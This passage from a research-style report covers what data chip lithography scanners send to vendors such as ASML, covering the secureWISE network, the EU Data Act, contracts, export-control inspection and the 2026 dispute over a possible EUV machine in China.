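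The vendor has its own records. The scheduler reports which files it has moved, and another program shows which customers the vendor's employees connect to and which services they use. If the fab's log and the vendor's reports disagreed about a transfer, someone could investigate. But an entry for a transferred file shows only that the file left the fab, so an investigator would need a copy to find out what was in it.

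In a *Semiconductor Engineering* article that PDF Solutions has republished, Rajendiran writes that the logs are kept for a long time but doesn't say how long. PDF Solutions maintains the fab servers that hold the logs, including their operating systems and virus definitions, so its staff must have some access to those machines. The company doesn't say whether staff can read or change entries.

### Encryption and security standards

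PDF Solutions encrypts the data twice. IPsec, a method for protecting network traffic, creates an encrypted tunnel between each site and the hub. Inside the tunnel, TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, protects the data between the endpoints, so the data would stay encrypted even if an eavesdropper broke into the tunnel. Neither layer can show whether a log was accurate when it left the scanner.

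The company also describes serviceNET as completely separate from the internet, but Perry's patent shows fabs and vendors reaching the hub through encrypted tunnels over the internet. Both descriptions could be true if the company means that outsiders on the internet can't reach the network, so the company's description doesn't establish that the network has its own cables everywhere.

Abegglen calls secureWISE a "zero-breach" architecture with a record of more than 20 years. This is the seller's claim, and no independent investigation of it appears to be public. PDF Solutions' *Annual Highlights 2025* (2026) reports that the network is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certification is evidence of orderly procedures, but it doesn't prove that the network has never been breached.

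PDF Solutions gives the server's availability as 99.904%, which would mean about 8.4 hours of downtime a year. It also mentions a performance figure of 98.5%, presumably the target, which would allow about 131 hours. A gap in the data at ASML could therefore be due to the network rather than the scanner.

SEMI has published three voluntary standards on the security of equipment in fabs. E187, from January 2022, sets basic requirements for new machines, such as operating system support, network security and protection against malware. E188, from February 2022, covers the risk that a vendor brings malware into the fab over a network or on removable media during installation, repairs or upgrades. According to SEMI, E191, from October 2024, specifies what a vendor's computers must report about themselves. The first version covers only the operating system's maker, name, version and build number.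 The host can request these details over SECS-II (Fuchigami and Dunne, *New SEMI Cybersecurity Standards Address the Challenges of Diverse Computing Devices*), so the details go to the fab and not to the vendor. In October 2025, SEMI's committee approved work on adding more information. Rajendiran points out that the three standards deliberately leave the network's design open. A fab can comply with them whether it uses secureWISE, another connection or none.

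### How large is the network?

PDF Solutions' figures have changed considerably within about a year:

| Date | Sites | Equipment makers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Over 190 fabs | Over 100 | Several petabytes a year |
| December 2025 | Over 300 manufacturing locations | Over 100 | "Exabyte-scale" in total |
| May 2026 | Over 300 "manufacturing integration points" | Over 50 | Not stated |

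The number of sites may have risen partly because the definition changed. A "manufacturing location" could be a plant that packages and tests chips, and in 2025 the company said secureWISE also served solar and chemical plants. But PDF Solutions' *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges through Robust Industry Standards and Globally Secure Frameworks* describes the network as connecting over 300 fabs, with tens of thousands of machines and eight data hubs. The company doesn't explain why the number of equipment makers fell from over 100 to over 50. It may have counted only direct subscribers the second time.

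The data volumes are also hard to reconcile. An exabyte is 1,000 petabytes, so moving one exabyte in 20 years would average 50 petabytes a year. Few people would call that "multiple petabytes", and traffic was surely lower in the early years. Gerhardt reports that machine data have tripled over the past ten years, or about 12% growth a year.

Even 50 petabytes a year, spread across 300 sites, would be only about 460 gigabytes a day per site, shared among all the vendors there. ASML reports several terabytes a day, and if that comes from a single machine, most of the data can't be leaving the fab over this network.

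In February 2025, PDF Solutions said secureWISE was in over 90% of the world's 300 mm wafer fabs. This is good evidence that most advanced fabs have the equipment for a remote connection, but it doesn't show how many of their scanners use the connection or which of the four functions each fab permits. Abegglen, for example, announced that Intel was making secureWISE its standard and introducing it worldwide, which suggests that Intel's sites had not all used it in the same way before.

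### Nikon and Canon

Nikon had its own remote systems by 2009. Nikon (2009) described two for its staff and one for its customers:

- Multi-User Remote Connectivity (MRC) let Nikon's engineers read log files, install software updates and, if necessary, operate a machine remotely.
- Remote Equipment Monitoring (REM) ran on Nikon's network and received data that computers at the customers' sites sent to it.
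- The Lithography Equipment Engineering System (LEES) collected and stored data in the customer's own fab, for the customer's engineers.

MRC therefore allowed both reading and acting, while REM only received data. Both were free for customers in the United States and Europe with a service contract, but the customer had to set up the network. Nikon was also willing to use another company's connection, so some Nikon scanners may be on secureWISE.

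In one case, someone using LEES noticed unstable wafer rotation on a scanner. The first wafer of each lot differed from the rest because of a fault in the prealigner, which roughly positions a wafer before the precise alignment. After the repair, Nikon's service engineers began checking other connected machines of the same type for this pattern, so they could order the part before a machine failed.

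This account is 17 years old, and Nikon's current arrangements are not public in the same detail. Canon has published less. It doesn't name the secure network that its optional remote service uses or explain who approves a connection.

### Fabs without a remote connection

Some fabs don't allow vendors to connect at all. Abegglen complains that for over 20 years many in the industry have treated remote access as impossible, because they consider it unsafe or their security rules forbid it. He lists USB drives, email attachments and unofficial connections as the riskier alternatives. PDF Solutions gains customers if fabs give up these methods, so it has a reason to exaggerate how risky and common they are. But E188's rules for removable media suggest that hand-carried files are a normal part of equipment service.

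No public source appears to name a fab that permits only on-site access to its scanners. In such a fab, a vendor's engineer would read the logs at the machine, or a fab employee would copy selected files onto a drive. The vendor would receive data mainly after something went wrong, and might have nothing from the months between problems. The secureWISE logs would not include these transfers, so the only record might be a service report or the fab's list of removable media.

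Vendors can also help remotely without connecting to the machine. When travel from Europe to the United States stopped in 2020, ASML's experts used augmented reality to guide people through repairs in customers' cleanrooms, according to ASML's *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic*. An expert watching this way may be able to read a scanner's screen, even if the fab lets no files leave the building.

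## Which data reach the vendor, and which stay in the fab?

Theses and project descriptions from inside ASML are strong evidence that the company holds event logs, error records and downtime figures from scanners in its customers' fabs. There is much less evidence about recipes, reticle names and measurements of individual wafers, and most of it shows only that such data can leave a fab if the fab agrees. Nearly all the evidence concerns ASML, because Nikon and Canon have published less about what their engineers receive.

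### What ASML collects from customers' machines

According to ASML's *Graduation assignment*, a notice for a student project with a January 2019 deadline, the company collected thousands of signals every day from all its machines in the field. "All" is probably too strong, since some fabs don't let vendors connect.

The machines sample these signals at intervals of minutes, hours or days. At 12 seconds per wafer, one reading a minute would cover only one wafer in five. Signals like these could reveal a temperature that rises slowly over a week, but they can't contain a separate dose value for every field.

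ASML also collects event logs from thousands of machines. *Visual Analysis of equipment failure patterns at ASML*, Verploegen's project at Eindhoven, describes the software that uses these logs to diagnose failures in nearly real time. The software can often recommend a repair as well. ASML keeps a database that describes each failure by a set of standard symptoms from the log, and the software compares a machine's symptoms with rules and with earlier failures. The rules often overlap, so one failure can have several possible diagnoses, and Verploegen's task was to build a display that would help experts compare them. Some of the diagnostic software may run inside the fabs, but the database covers thousands of machines, so it has to be kept somewhere central.

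The year of customer-site errors in Berghuis's Delft thesis came from ASML's database for performance, monitoring and analysis, which gains a record whenever an error occurs on a machine. The records contained the date, the error code, the machine number and the hours of unscheduled downtime. The database also listed each machine's customer, country or state, and factory, and the levelling options the customer had chosen.

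ASML knew much less about what a machine had been doing when an error occurred. Six of the 4,548 downtime values were longer than 20 hours, so Berghuis looked them up in a separate diagnostic tool. Three of the errors had occurred during tests, and one machine had stopped because of an earthquake. The tool had no information on the other two. Across the data set, ASML could tell whether a machine was in production for only about half of the errors, and only by looking up each one by hand. Berghuis therefore treated nearly all the errors as production errors.

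Berghuis set aside data on rejected wafers and aborted lots as inconsistent, so ASML also had those data in some form. Berghuis doesn't explain the inconsistency. Some fabs may have withheld the data, or different machines may have recorded rejections differently.

The table of lots that Liu matched with one scanner's event log also came from inside ASML, where Liu worked in the customer support department. For each lot, it gives an identifier, the start and end times, when the first wafer started and the last one ended, and whether the scanner had to exchange the reticle or change the illumination. It has many other columns that Liu didn't need.

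The scanner was probably a customer's, though Liu doesn't name its owner. The table's 5,659 lots would contain about 141,000 wafers if all were full, and exposing those at 12 seconds each would take nearly three weeks without a break. ASML is unlikely to have exposed that many wafers as a test.

The study aimed to explain the time between lots, usually about 14 seconds. One event code indicated that the machine had been idle for at least a minute. The analysis suggested that too many reticle movements were delaying this scanner. ASML can see from data like these when a scanner is waiting for work, so the data describe the fab as much as the machine.

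### Wafer tables that customers replace on their own

Customers can also carry out repairs that ASML doesn't see. The Utrecht thesis by Nijenhuis reports that ASML can miss wafer table replacements on dry XT machines when customers use another supplier or skip ASML's standard recovery procedure. These missed replacements make ASML's estimates of a table's remaining life unreliable.

Suppose a machine's table was installed in January 2015, and the customer replaced it in January 2019 and again in January 2023. Each table lasted four years. If ASML's software misses the first replacement, it records one table that lasted eight years. If it instead reports a false replacement in January 2016, it splits the first table's life into one year and three years.

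Nijenhuis found both kinds of error by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the share of parts that survive to each age. At each step, the method multiplies the previous estimate by the share of parts that survived the latest period:

S_new = S_old × (1 − d/n)

Here n is the number of parts in use at the start of the period and d is the number replaced during it. In an invented group of 20 tables, the software reports 2 replacements in the first year and 6 among the other 18 in the second. The estimated share still working after two years is 18/20 × 12/18, or 60%. If the 2 early replacements were false alarms and those tables are still working, the true share is 14/20, or 70%.

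ASML's existing rule-based software was too sensitive early in a table's life and missed many tables that customers had used until they failed. Nijenhuis wanted to replace the rules with a model trained on examples, but had only 64 confirmed replacements. The rest of the data was unlabeled and included both replacements and ordinary operation.

Nijenhuis therefore used positive and unlabelled learning, a group of methods for data in which only some of the positive cases have labels. Suppose a random quarter of all replacements are labelled. If records of a certain kind have a 20% chance of being labelled, the chance that such a record is a replacement is 20% divided by 25%, or 80%. But the labels may not be a random sample. If most come from customers who follow ASML's procedure, a model could learn to recognise the procedure instead of the replacement. Nijenhuis found that these methods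 depend heavily on assumptions about how many replacements there are and how some of them came to be labelled.

To reduce this problem, Nijenhuis looked for data that were useful whichever procedure the customer had followed. Two such sources were productivity data and a measure called wafer table push time. Nijenhuis combined them with the diagnostic tests in a logistic regression model, which calculates the probability of a replacement from a weighted sum of its inputs. The model clearly outperformed the old rules.

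Nijenhuis also tested two versions of the model adapted for unlabelled data. On public data sets, both needed labels for only a small fraction of the cases. Their accuracy on ASML's data was harder to judge, because the test data also contained unlabelled cases. If a model classifies an unlabelled case as a replacement, ASML may have missed a real replacement, or the model may be wrong.

The study also shows that ASML had productivity data for at least some dry XT machines, even though it couldn't reliably see their repairs. "Productivity data" could mean wafer counts or only machine speed. In either case, a fab can repair a scanner without telling ASML while the same scanner sends out data on its output or speed.

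### The data in four groups

The table sorts the main kinds of data by the strength of the public evidence about ASML. "Can reach" means that a technical route exists or that ASML has used such data in a particular project. It doesn't mean that fabs usually give permission.

| Data | Group | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Reach the vendor | Verploegen worked with a system that uses logs from thousands of machines in the field |
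| Errors and downtime | Reach the vendor | Berghuis used a year of records from customers' sites |
| Machine states | Reach the vendor | ASML derives them from the event log and uses them in reports and contracts |
| Wafer counts, as totals | Reach the vendor | ASML published a total of more than 400,000 wafers for its High NA machines |
| Recipes | Can reach the vendor if the fab permits | In Perry's network design, the fab's administrator decides which files a vendor may download |
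| Alignment and levelling data | Can reach the vendor if the fab permits | An ASML engineer used TWINSCAN alignment data, according to Digital Engineering 24/7, but the wafers' origin is not public; levelling errors do reach ASML |
| Overlay | Can reach the vendor if the fab permits | Theeuwes and colleagues used production data from SK hynix |
| Some wafer table replacements | Stay in the fab | Nijenhuis found that ASML can't reliably see them on dry XT machines |
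| Wafer counts for each lot | Unknown | Liu had the times of each lot; Berghuis found the rejection data inconsistent |
| Reticle identifiers | Unknown | Liu could see whether a lot needed a reticle exchange, but the columns used don't identify the reticle |
| Dose | Unknown | ASML collects thousands of signals but hasn't published a list of them |

This report lists almost no data as staying in the fab, because it is hard to prove that data never leave. For example, none of the studies of ASML's field data used a customer's recipes, which is consistent with fabs not sharing them. But this is weak evidence, because a student trying to explain downtime has little reason to ask for a recipe.

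A fab that releases its full event log may also release its reticle names, perhaps without intending to. Liu describes an event that records a reticle moving from one place in the scanner to another. The text of such an event might include the reticle's name or only the two places.

The vendor may also be able to calculate data that the fab hasn't sent. For example, suppose ASML receives the times of the invented lot L7731 but not its wafer count. The first wafer starts at 14:00:00 and the last one ends at 14:05:00, so the lot takes 300 seconds. If one wafer needs 36 seconds to go through the machine and another finishes every 12 seconds after it, the number of wafers is:

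1 + (300 − 36)/12 = 23

This is the correct number of exposed wafers. But if the fab's settings had slowed the machine to 13.2 seconds per wafer, the same calculation would give 21. If the vendor knew the machine's usual speed, the error would matter little in an estimate of a month's production. So a fab that wants to keep its volumes secret would also have to withhold the lot times, and probably the event log, which has entries for each wafer.

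For Nikon and Canon, the public evidence covers little more than log files and machine status.

### Why fabs guard some data and share the rest

A recipe's dose, focus and alignment settings come from many expensive experiments, and could save a competitor some of that work. The vendor also sells to the fab's competitors, so the fab has to trust the vendor's network and the discretion of the vendor's engineers.

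Reticle names can reveal products. If 30 new names with the same prefix appeared within a month, an observer who hadn't seen any of the patterns could guess that the fab was preparing a new chip.

Volumes are sensitive because they show how a fab's business is going. If a fab's exposure passes fell by 30% in a quarter, the vendor might learn about the drop in demand before investors did. The vendor would also know whether the customer was short of machines, which would help it negotiate the price of the next one.

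The industry has long treated these data as confidential. The International SEMATECH Manufacturing Initiative (ISMI), an industry research group, published guidelines for protecting intellectual property in chipmaking equipment. The guidelines cover recipes, run rates and equipment diagnostic data, according to CIOL, a trade publication. Recipes and run rates are mainly the chipmaker's secrets, while diagnostic data can also reveal how the vendor's machine works.

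Lammers (2020), in *Data and IP Security*, an article published by the equipment maker Applied Materials, describes the resulting dilemma. Chipmakers often need suppliers' help to solve problems faster than their rivals. Sharing data in the cloud makes this cheaper but puts the chipmaker's secrets at greater risk. An older article on I-Connect007 argues for diagnostic systems that work entirely inside the factory, so that no sensitive data leave the building. If a vendor accepted this at every site, it could no longer make comparisons like Berghuis's between machines at different customers' sites.

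Fabs still share machine data because a stopped scanner is expensive. ASML's student project notice estimates the cost at $20 per second, or $72,000 an hour. SEMI's *Ensuring proportionate application of the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) puts the loss from an idle production line at €50 per second, or €180,000 an hour. At ASML's estimate, an event log that helped an engineer finish a repair two hours sooner would save the fab $144,000.

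The vendor can also use the data to prevent stoppages. ASML has developed models that predict maintenance work up to three months ahead, according to the programme of PyData Eindhoven (2022). It also offers customers monitoring software that looks for lost productivity, drawing on a large database of performance benchmarks. A fab that contributes its data can therefore benefit from what ASML has learned elsewhere, and its competitors can benefit in the same way.

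A project at chipmaker TSMC's Fab 15B shows how large the benefit can be. ASML's team found that the fab was spending more than 300 hours a month cleaning small fibres out of the immersion hoods, which hold the water under the lens. The team proposed a cleaning wafer that the scanners could run during production. ASML's *Strengthening our customers’ trust* credits the wafer with solving 80% of the contamination problems and raising output by 1,700 wafers a day.

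These figures are roughly consistent. Saving 80% of 300 hours would free 240 hours a month, or about 8 hours a day across the fab's scanners. Exposing 1,700 more wafers in those 8 hours would require about 210 wafers an hour, a reasonable speed for an immersion scanner. The 1,700 are almost certainly exposure passes, since a finished wafer needs many of them. The team must have had the fab's downtime data to find the problem, but it could have obtained them on site.

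### What the contracts cover

Fabs and vendors set most of the rules for these data in private contracts. According to SEMI's 2026 paper, suppliers sell chipmaking equipment mainly through long-term agreements. Developing a machine often takes two to ten years and includes working with the customer to integrate recipes. A vendor's engineers may therefore see some recipes during development, even if the fab never later sends those recipes over a remote connection.

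A contract can also limit what the fab sees. SEMI's standards divide equipment data into "shareable" data, which the fab can read through a software interface, and "nonshareable" data, which the supplier withholds. Wang, Liu and colleagues explain in *Equipment Data is Valuable Only When it is Accessible* (2025) that the supplier decides which data are shareable through an agreement with each customer. Nonshareable data can include the supplier's trade secrets and values that appear only on a screen. ASML's developer notes in the event log might fall into this category. If so, the data a fab sends to its vendor could include information the fab can't read.

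The ISMI guidelines recommend a non-disclosure agreement that specifies how each side will use the data. The chipmaker identifies the secrets in its process, and the equipment maker those in its machine. At the end of a machine's life, both sides' confidential information has to be deleted from it. Otherwise, the buyer of a used scanner could find the previous owner's recipes. An old machine may therefore lack production records because they were deleted, as required, before it was sold.

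Maintenance contracts also create a need for data. Under a performance-based contract, the equipment maker is responsible for keeping the machine available, as Rollerman explains in the description of a master's project at ASML. The vendor and the fab then need to agree on how long the machine was down and whose fault it was. Berghuis's search options reflect this by letting the user choose between downtime for which ASML was accountable and downtime for which it wasn't.

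Permission to use data for repairs doesn't automatically cover other purposes. A fab might let ASML read an error log to fix a scanner but object if ASML used the same log to train a model or advise a competitor. A clear contract would specify which uses are allowed, how long ASML could keep the log, and whether ASML could still use it after the service agreement ended. These terms depend on each chipmaker's agreement with ASML.

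### Does the EU Data Act cover a scanner?

The European Union's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), limits what a fab and its vendor can agree to. Since September 2025, it has given the user of a connected product a right to the product's data and restricted what the maker can do with them.

Its definition of a connected product, which appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)68*, has three parts, and a scanner appears to meet all of them:

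- The product must collect or generate data about its use or environment. A scanner's event log and temperature readings are clearly data of this kind.
- It must be able to communicate the data over a network, through a physical connection or on the device itself. A scanner in a fab that bans remote access therefore still qualifies.
- Its main function must not be to store, process or transmit data for someone other than the user. A scanner's main function is to print patterns on wafers.

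The Act covers more than consumer goods. Luxinnovation, Luxembourg's innovation agency, gives an industrial machine as an example of a connected product. In its position paper *The Data Act* (2026), Siemens asks the EU to exclude dealings between businesses from the rules on product data, which implies that the rules now cover them.

The Data Act very probably covers a scanner in a European fab, since its definition of covered products has no exception for custom-built machines. A scanner maker might object that its machines are custom-built and not ordinary products on the market. SEMI makes a similar argument about the Cyber Resilience Act, a different EU law, stressing that suppliers tailor their equipment to each customer. But SEMI mainly asks for exemptions, more time and clearer rules for tailor-made products, which implies that the law applies to them.

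The fab, as the user, can request the data that the maker has readily available. The relevant article, which Siemens quotes, requires the maker to provide the data free of charge, without undue delay and at the same quality that the maker has. Where technically feasible, the fab can receive the data continuously and in real time. The maker must also provide the information needed to interpret them.

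That last duty could be valuable to a fab, because a log full of codes would be of little use without explanations. Suppose a European fab asks ASML for its records from the day the fab exposed lot L7731. If ASML has the event log, the fab could also ask what the codes in it mean.

ASML could claim that some explanations are trade secrets, and the fab would then have to take measures to keep them confidential. ASML could refuse to disclose them only in exceptional circumstances, if it showed that disclosure was highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite those measures. It would have to explain the refusal in writing and notify the authorities.

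Under Article 4, which DATUREX reproduces, a company that holds non-personal data from the product, such as its maker, may use the data only under a contract with the user. It may not use them to learn about the user's finances, assets or production methods in a way that could harm the user's commercial position. It may give the data to third parties only to fulfil its contract with the user.

Under these rules, ASML would need a contract to include a European fab's errors in a comparison like Berghuis's. With a contract, it could study why a sensor fails more often at some sites, but it probably couldn't use the same records to estimate the fab's output and then demand a higher price for the next scanner. Some uses are harder to judge. For example, studying how customers' settings affect a machine's speed improves the product but also reveals something about those customers' production methods.

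Siemens argues that the Act does more harm than good. It says companies that trade with one another already manage data sharing through contracts. It also warns that customers who refuse permission will leave gaps in the data that European manufacturers need to train AI models, while competitors outside Europe face no such limits. Siemens makes industrial machines, so it has an interest in looser rules. Its first point partly holds for scanners, because a large chipmaker can negotiate with ASML without help from the law. A small research fab with one old scanner has less bargaining power and more to gain from the Act. The Act protects users in the EU, so a chipmaker in Taiwan or South Korea still depends mainly on its contract.

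In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new reason for makers to refuse access to data, as quoted by Siemens. A maker could refuse if disclosure created a high risk that its trade secrets would reach companies in countries with weaker legal protection, or EU companies controlled by such foreign companies. A fab's right to its scanner's data could then depend partly on who owns the fab.

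The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the EU's member states had agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) lists the protection of trade secrets among the position's aims. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The present rules continue to apply until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

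## What could an outside inspector learn from these records?

An outside inspector, such as an official checking that a fab obeys export controls, would depend on records that the fab and the vendor keep for their own purposes. None of these records is enough to fully answer any of the five questions in the table.

| Question | Most useful records | Who holds them | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
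| Where is the machine? | The vendor's list of machines and sites, and the remote connection through a fab's server | The vendor, and the fab for its own machines | Whether a disconnected or resold machine is still at its listed site |
| Is it running? | Event log, machine states, pulse count of the light source | The fab; also the vendor for event logs and states, if the machine is connected | The purpose of the work, and the reason for any gap |
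| How many wafers has it exposed? | Lot reports and wafer events, with the pulse count as a check | The fab; the vendor has at least some totals | How many passes were rework, tests or further layers on the same wafers |
| With which reticles? | Reticle identifiers in lot reports and E109 events | The fab; unknown for the vendor | Which pattern is on the reticle |
| Has it been altered? | Software versions, parts records, test results, the log of remote uploads | Partly the fab, partly the vendor | Changes the fab made on its own |

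These records give only indirect evidence of a machine's location. ASML's log entries contain a machine number but no position, and its database links that number to a factory only because someone entered the factory's details. A remote connection is better evidence, because the data arrive through a server in a particular factory. But someone could in principle move the machine and keep sending fake logs through the old server, which only a visit would reveal. An inspector on site could also check the machine's identity by repeating some of the vendor's tests, because lens and stage errors differ slightly between machines.

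The inspector could check the number of wafers by comparing the fab's reports with the laser's pulse count. Suppose a fab reports 100,000 exposure passes in a month, with 96 fields per pass and 600 pulses per field. The laser should have fired 100,000 × 96 × 600 = 5.76 billion times. If its counter rose by 6.9 billion, the extra 1.14 billion pulses would be enough for about 19,800 more passes.

The fab may have left those passes out of its reports. But calibrations also use pulses, and a higher dose uses more pulses per field. At 720 pulses per field, the reported 100,000 passes would need about 6.9 billion pulses, which would explain the whole difference. To rule out a higher dose, the inspector would need the recipes, which are among the fab's most closely guarded data.

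A reticle's identifier doesn't reveal which circuit pattern is on the reticle, so the inspector would have to examine the reticle or ask its manufacturer. Alterations to the scanner are also hard to trace, because if the fab bought a part elsewhere and fitted it itself, the part wouldn't appear in the vendor's parts records or the fab's log of remote uploads.

Disconnected machines send the vendor nothing, so the inspector would have to collect their records at the fab. A fab could alter its archive before handing it over, because SECS/GEM messages have no digital signatures. Complete logs could expose the fab's and the vendor's trade secrets, so both would resist giving them to a foreign government.

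### The dispute of June 2026

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that an EUV machine might be operating in China. Bloomberg reported this on 19 June 2026. Neither side has published any data from a machine.

Anonymous senior US officials told Bloomberg that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (2026), this included systems for transporting EUV machines. The officials declined to share their evidence because it was sensitive. TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) notes that they also didn't say they had proof of an EUV machine operating in China. According to Gore-Langton, the commerce department didn't answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any proof.

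ASML denies shipping China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. It repeatedly asked for the evidence and received none, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, published in July. Some people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" but "not unfounded". The Dutch trade minister said on 2 July that his government was not investigating it at the time. There was still no public evidence on 29 July, when *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) discussed what China could learn from such a machine.

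ASML's main response was a document that it circulated among officials in Washington. Bloomberg reviewed it, and TechSpot quotes parts of it. According to the document, 314 EUV machines are in use worldwide, 26 have been decommissioned, and none of the 340 are in China. ASML also wrote that it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in these machines, but it has not published any logs or connection times.

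Some news reports made the claim sound stronger. TechSpot wrote that ASML can track every EUV system in real time, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the scanners communicate with ASML continuously. The wording quoted from the document is weaker, since a machine that reported only once an hour would also reveal a lost connection.

If ASML's claim is true, every fab with a working EUV machine must allow some kind of remote connection. Other public sources establish less than this, and nobody outside ASML appears to have confirmed it. The claim doesn't apply to DUV machines.

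An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, and ASML also says customers can't move one without its help. This makes the connection data more useful, because network faults usually last for hours, while dismantling a scanner, flying it to another country and recalibrating it would take weeks at least. A stolen machine would therefore leave an unusually long gap in the connection data, unless someone sent false data in its place.

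Monitoring can't cover the 26 decommissioned machines if they are switched off. ASML would need records of their storage or dismantling to show where they are, or someone would have to go and look.

ASML could give an auditor the serial number, site and time of last contact for each of the 314 machines in use. These 942 values would not reveal any recipes or production volumes. The auditor could compare the contact times with the access logs in the fabs. If one machine were missing, visiting 30 of the 314 at random would give the auditor only about a 10% chance of choosing it. With the contact times, the auditor could start with the machines that had gone longest without contact. If US officials gave ASML a serial number, the check would be much simpler still.

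Even a perfect account of ASML's 340 machines wouldn't prove that China has no EUV machine. The Economist cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers completed a prototype in China in early 2025, though it had not yet made working chips. ASML would have no data from a machine it didn't build. Many industry experts think it highly unlikely that a whole ASML machine reached China, but some believe components could have, through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Customs and sales records would be more useful than scanner logs for tracing such components.

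### Proposals for verifying an agreement

Researchers have suggested inspecting chip factories to verify international agreements on AI, but no published proposal appears to explain how inspectors would obtain or check a scanner's own logs.

In 2024, Akash Wasil and colleagues suggested counting lithography machines to set an upper limit on a fab's output. This requires a complete list of machines. ASML says it has a complete list for EUV, but its list of older DUV machines may be less reliable because brokers resell them and some owners repair them without ASML.

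The limit would also be loose. In the invented example earlier, the scanner made 3,000 exposure passes in 15 productive hours. At the same speed, it would have made 4,800 in 24 hours, so a limit based on the machine alone would be 60% above its actual use. Logs could narrow the gap, but the fab holds the most complete logs.

In 2023, Mauricio Baker described putting instruments on chipmaking machines. These instruments could reveal under-reported production, but only if the government of the country where the factory is located let inspectors install them and protect them from tampering.

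Counting exposures is practical. An inspector's instrument could count them from the laser's firing signals, as Gigaphoton's monitoring system does, without recording the names of lots, recipes or reticles. It couldn't distinguish production wafers from test wafers, but it would avoid much of the conflict over trade secrets.

Inspectors could also ask the vendor for the event logs it collects, but the vendor's contracts with fabs may forbid sharing them, and so may the EU's Data Act. Inspectors would therefore probably need the fab's consent or a new law. Fabs might disconnect their machines if they knew the logs would go to a government.

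### Would a ban on servicing cut off the data?

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban new sales. According to The Economist, it would also restrict servicing, spare parts and software support for the hundreds of ASML DUV machines already in China. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), one of the sponsors, says the bill would cut off servicing and technical support for every facility run by the Chinese chipmakers CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC.

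The Netherlands and Japan currently let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, even models they can no longer sell there, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The MATCH Act would give US allies 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign companies whose machines depend on American technology. Nikon and Canon are also among the main targets, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

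A ban would probably cut off most of the vendor's data, an effect the public debate has hardly touched on. The vendor's engineers could no longer read logs in the fab, and the fab would have little reason to keep a remote connection that no longer led to repairs.

A ban on servicing wouldn't have to end the data transfers. Downloading a log doesn't change the machine, so regulators could define servicing in a way that lets the vendor keep receiving logs. The fab would still have to agree, and it might refuse to keep sending data to a company that could no longer help it.

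ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has argued that the company should keep servicing its machines in China. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, he said ASML wants to keep control of the machines so that Chinese companies don't maintain them independently and possibly leak sensitive information. He was concerned about ASML's technology, but his argument also applies to government monitoring, because a vendor that services a machine learns where it is and whether it works. ASML also has a financial interest, since DUV-related exports to China brought in about a third of its revenue in 2025.

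ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). If he is right, more of China's future scanners would come from companies that send no data to ASML, Nikon or Canon.

Supporters of the bill would rather keep the machines from running than monitor them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours the bill, says DUV machines need constant servicing and that a ban could make Huawei's existing ones obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect advanced tools to fail within a year. Supporters could add that access to data hasn't restrained anyone so far, since ASML has continued to service machines in fabs known to make advanced chips.

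The Dutch government also opposes the bill, but not because of the data. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) lists the government's reasons as sovereignty and economic risk. In November, the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

How much the lost data would matter depends on how long the scanners could run without their makers. ChinaTalk points out that many of ASML's service engineers in China are Chinese and could take jobs with the fabs. Parts would be harder to replace, though a fab might buy a new laser from a Chinese company such as Beijing RSLaser when an old one wore out. A Chinese supplier would then probably hold any copy of the new laser's pulse count kept outside the fab.

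If the scanners soon stopped for lack of parts, inspectors would have little left to monitor. ChinaTalk expects China to have more trouble replacing lithography machines than other chipmaking tools, which supports the case for a ban. But even by FDD Action's estimate, some scanners could keep running for a few years while sending their makers little or no data.
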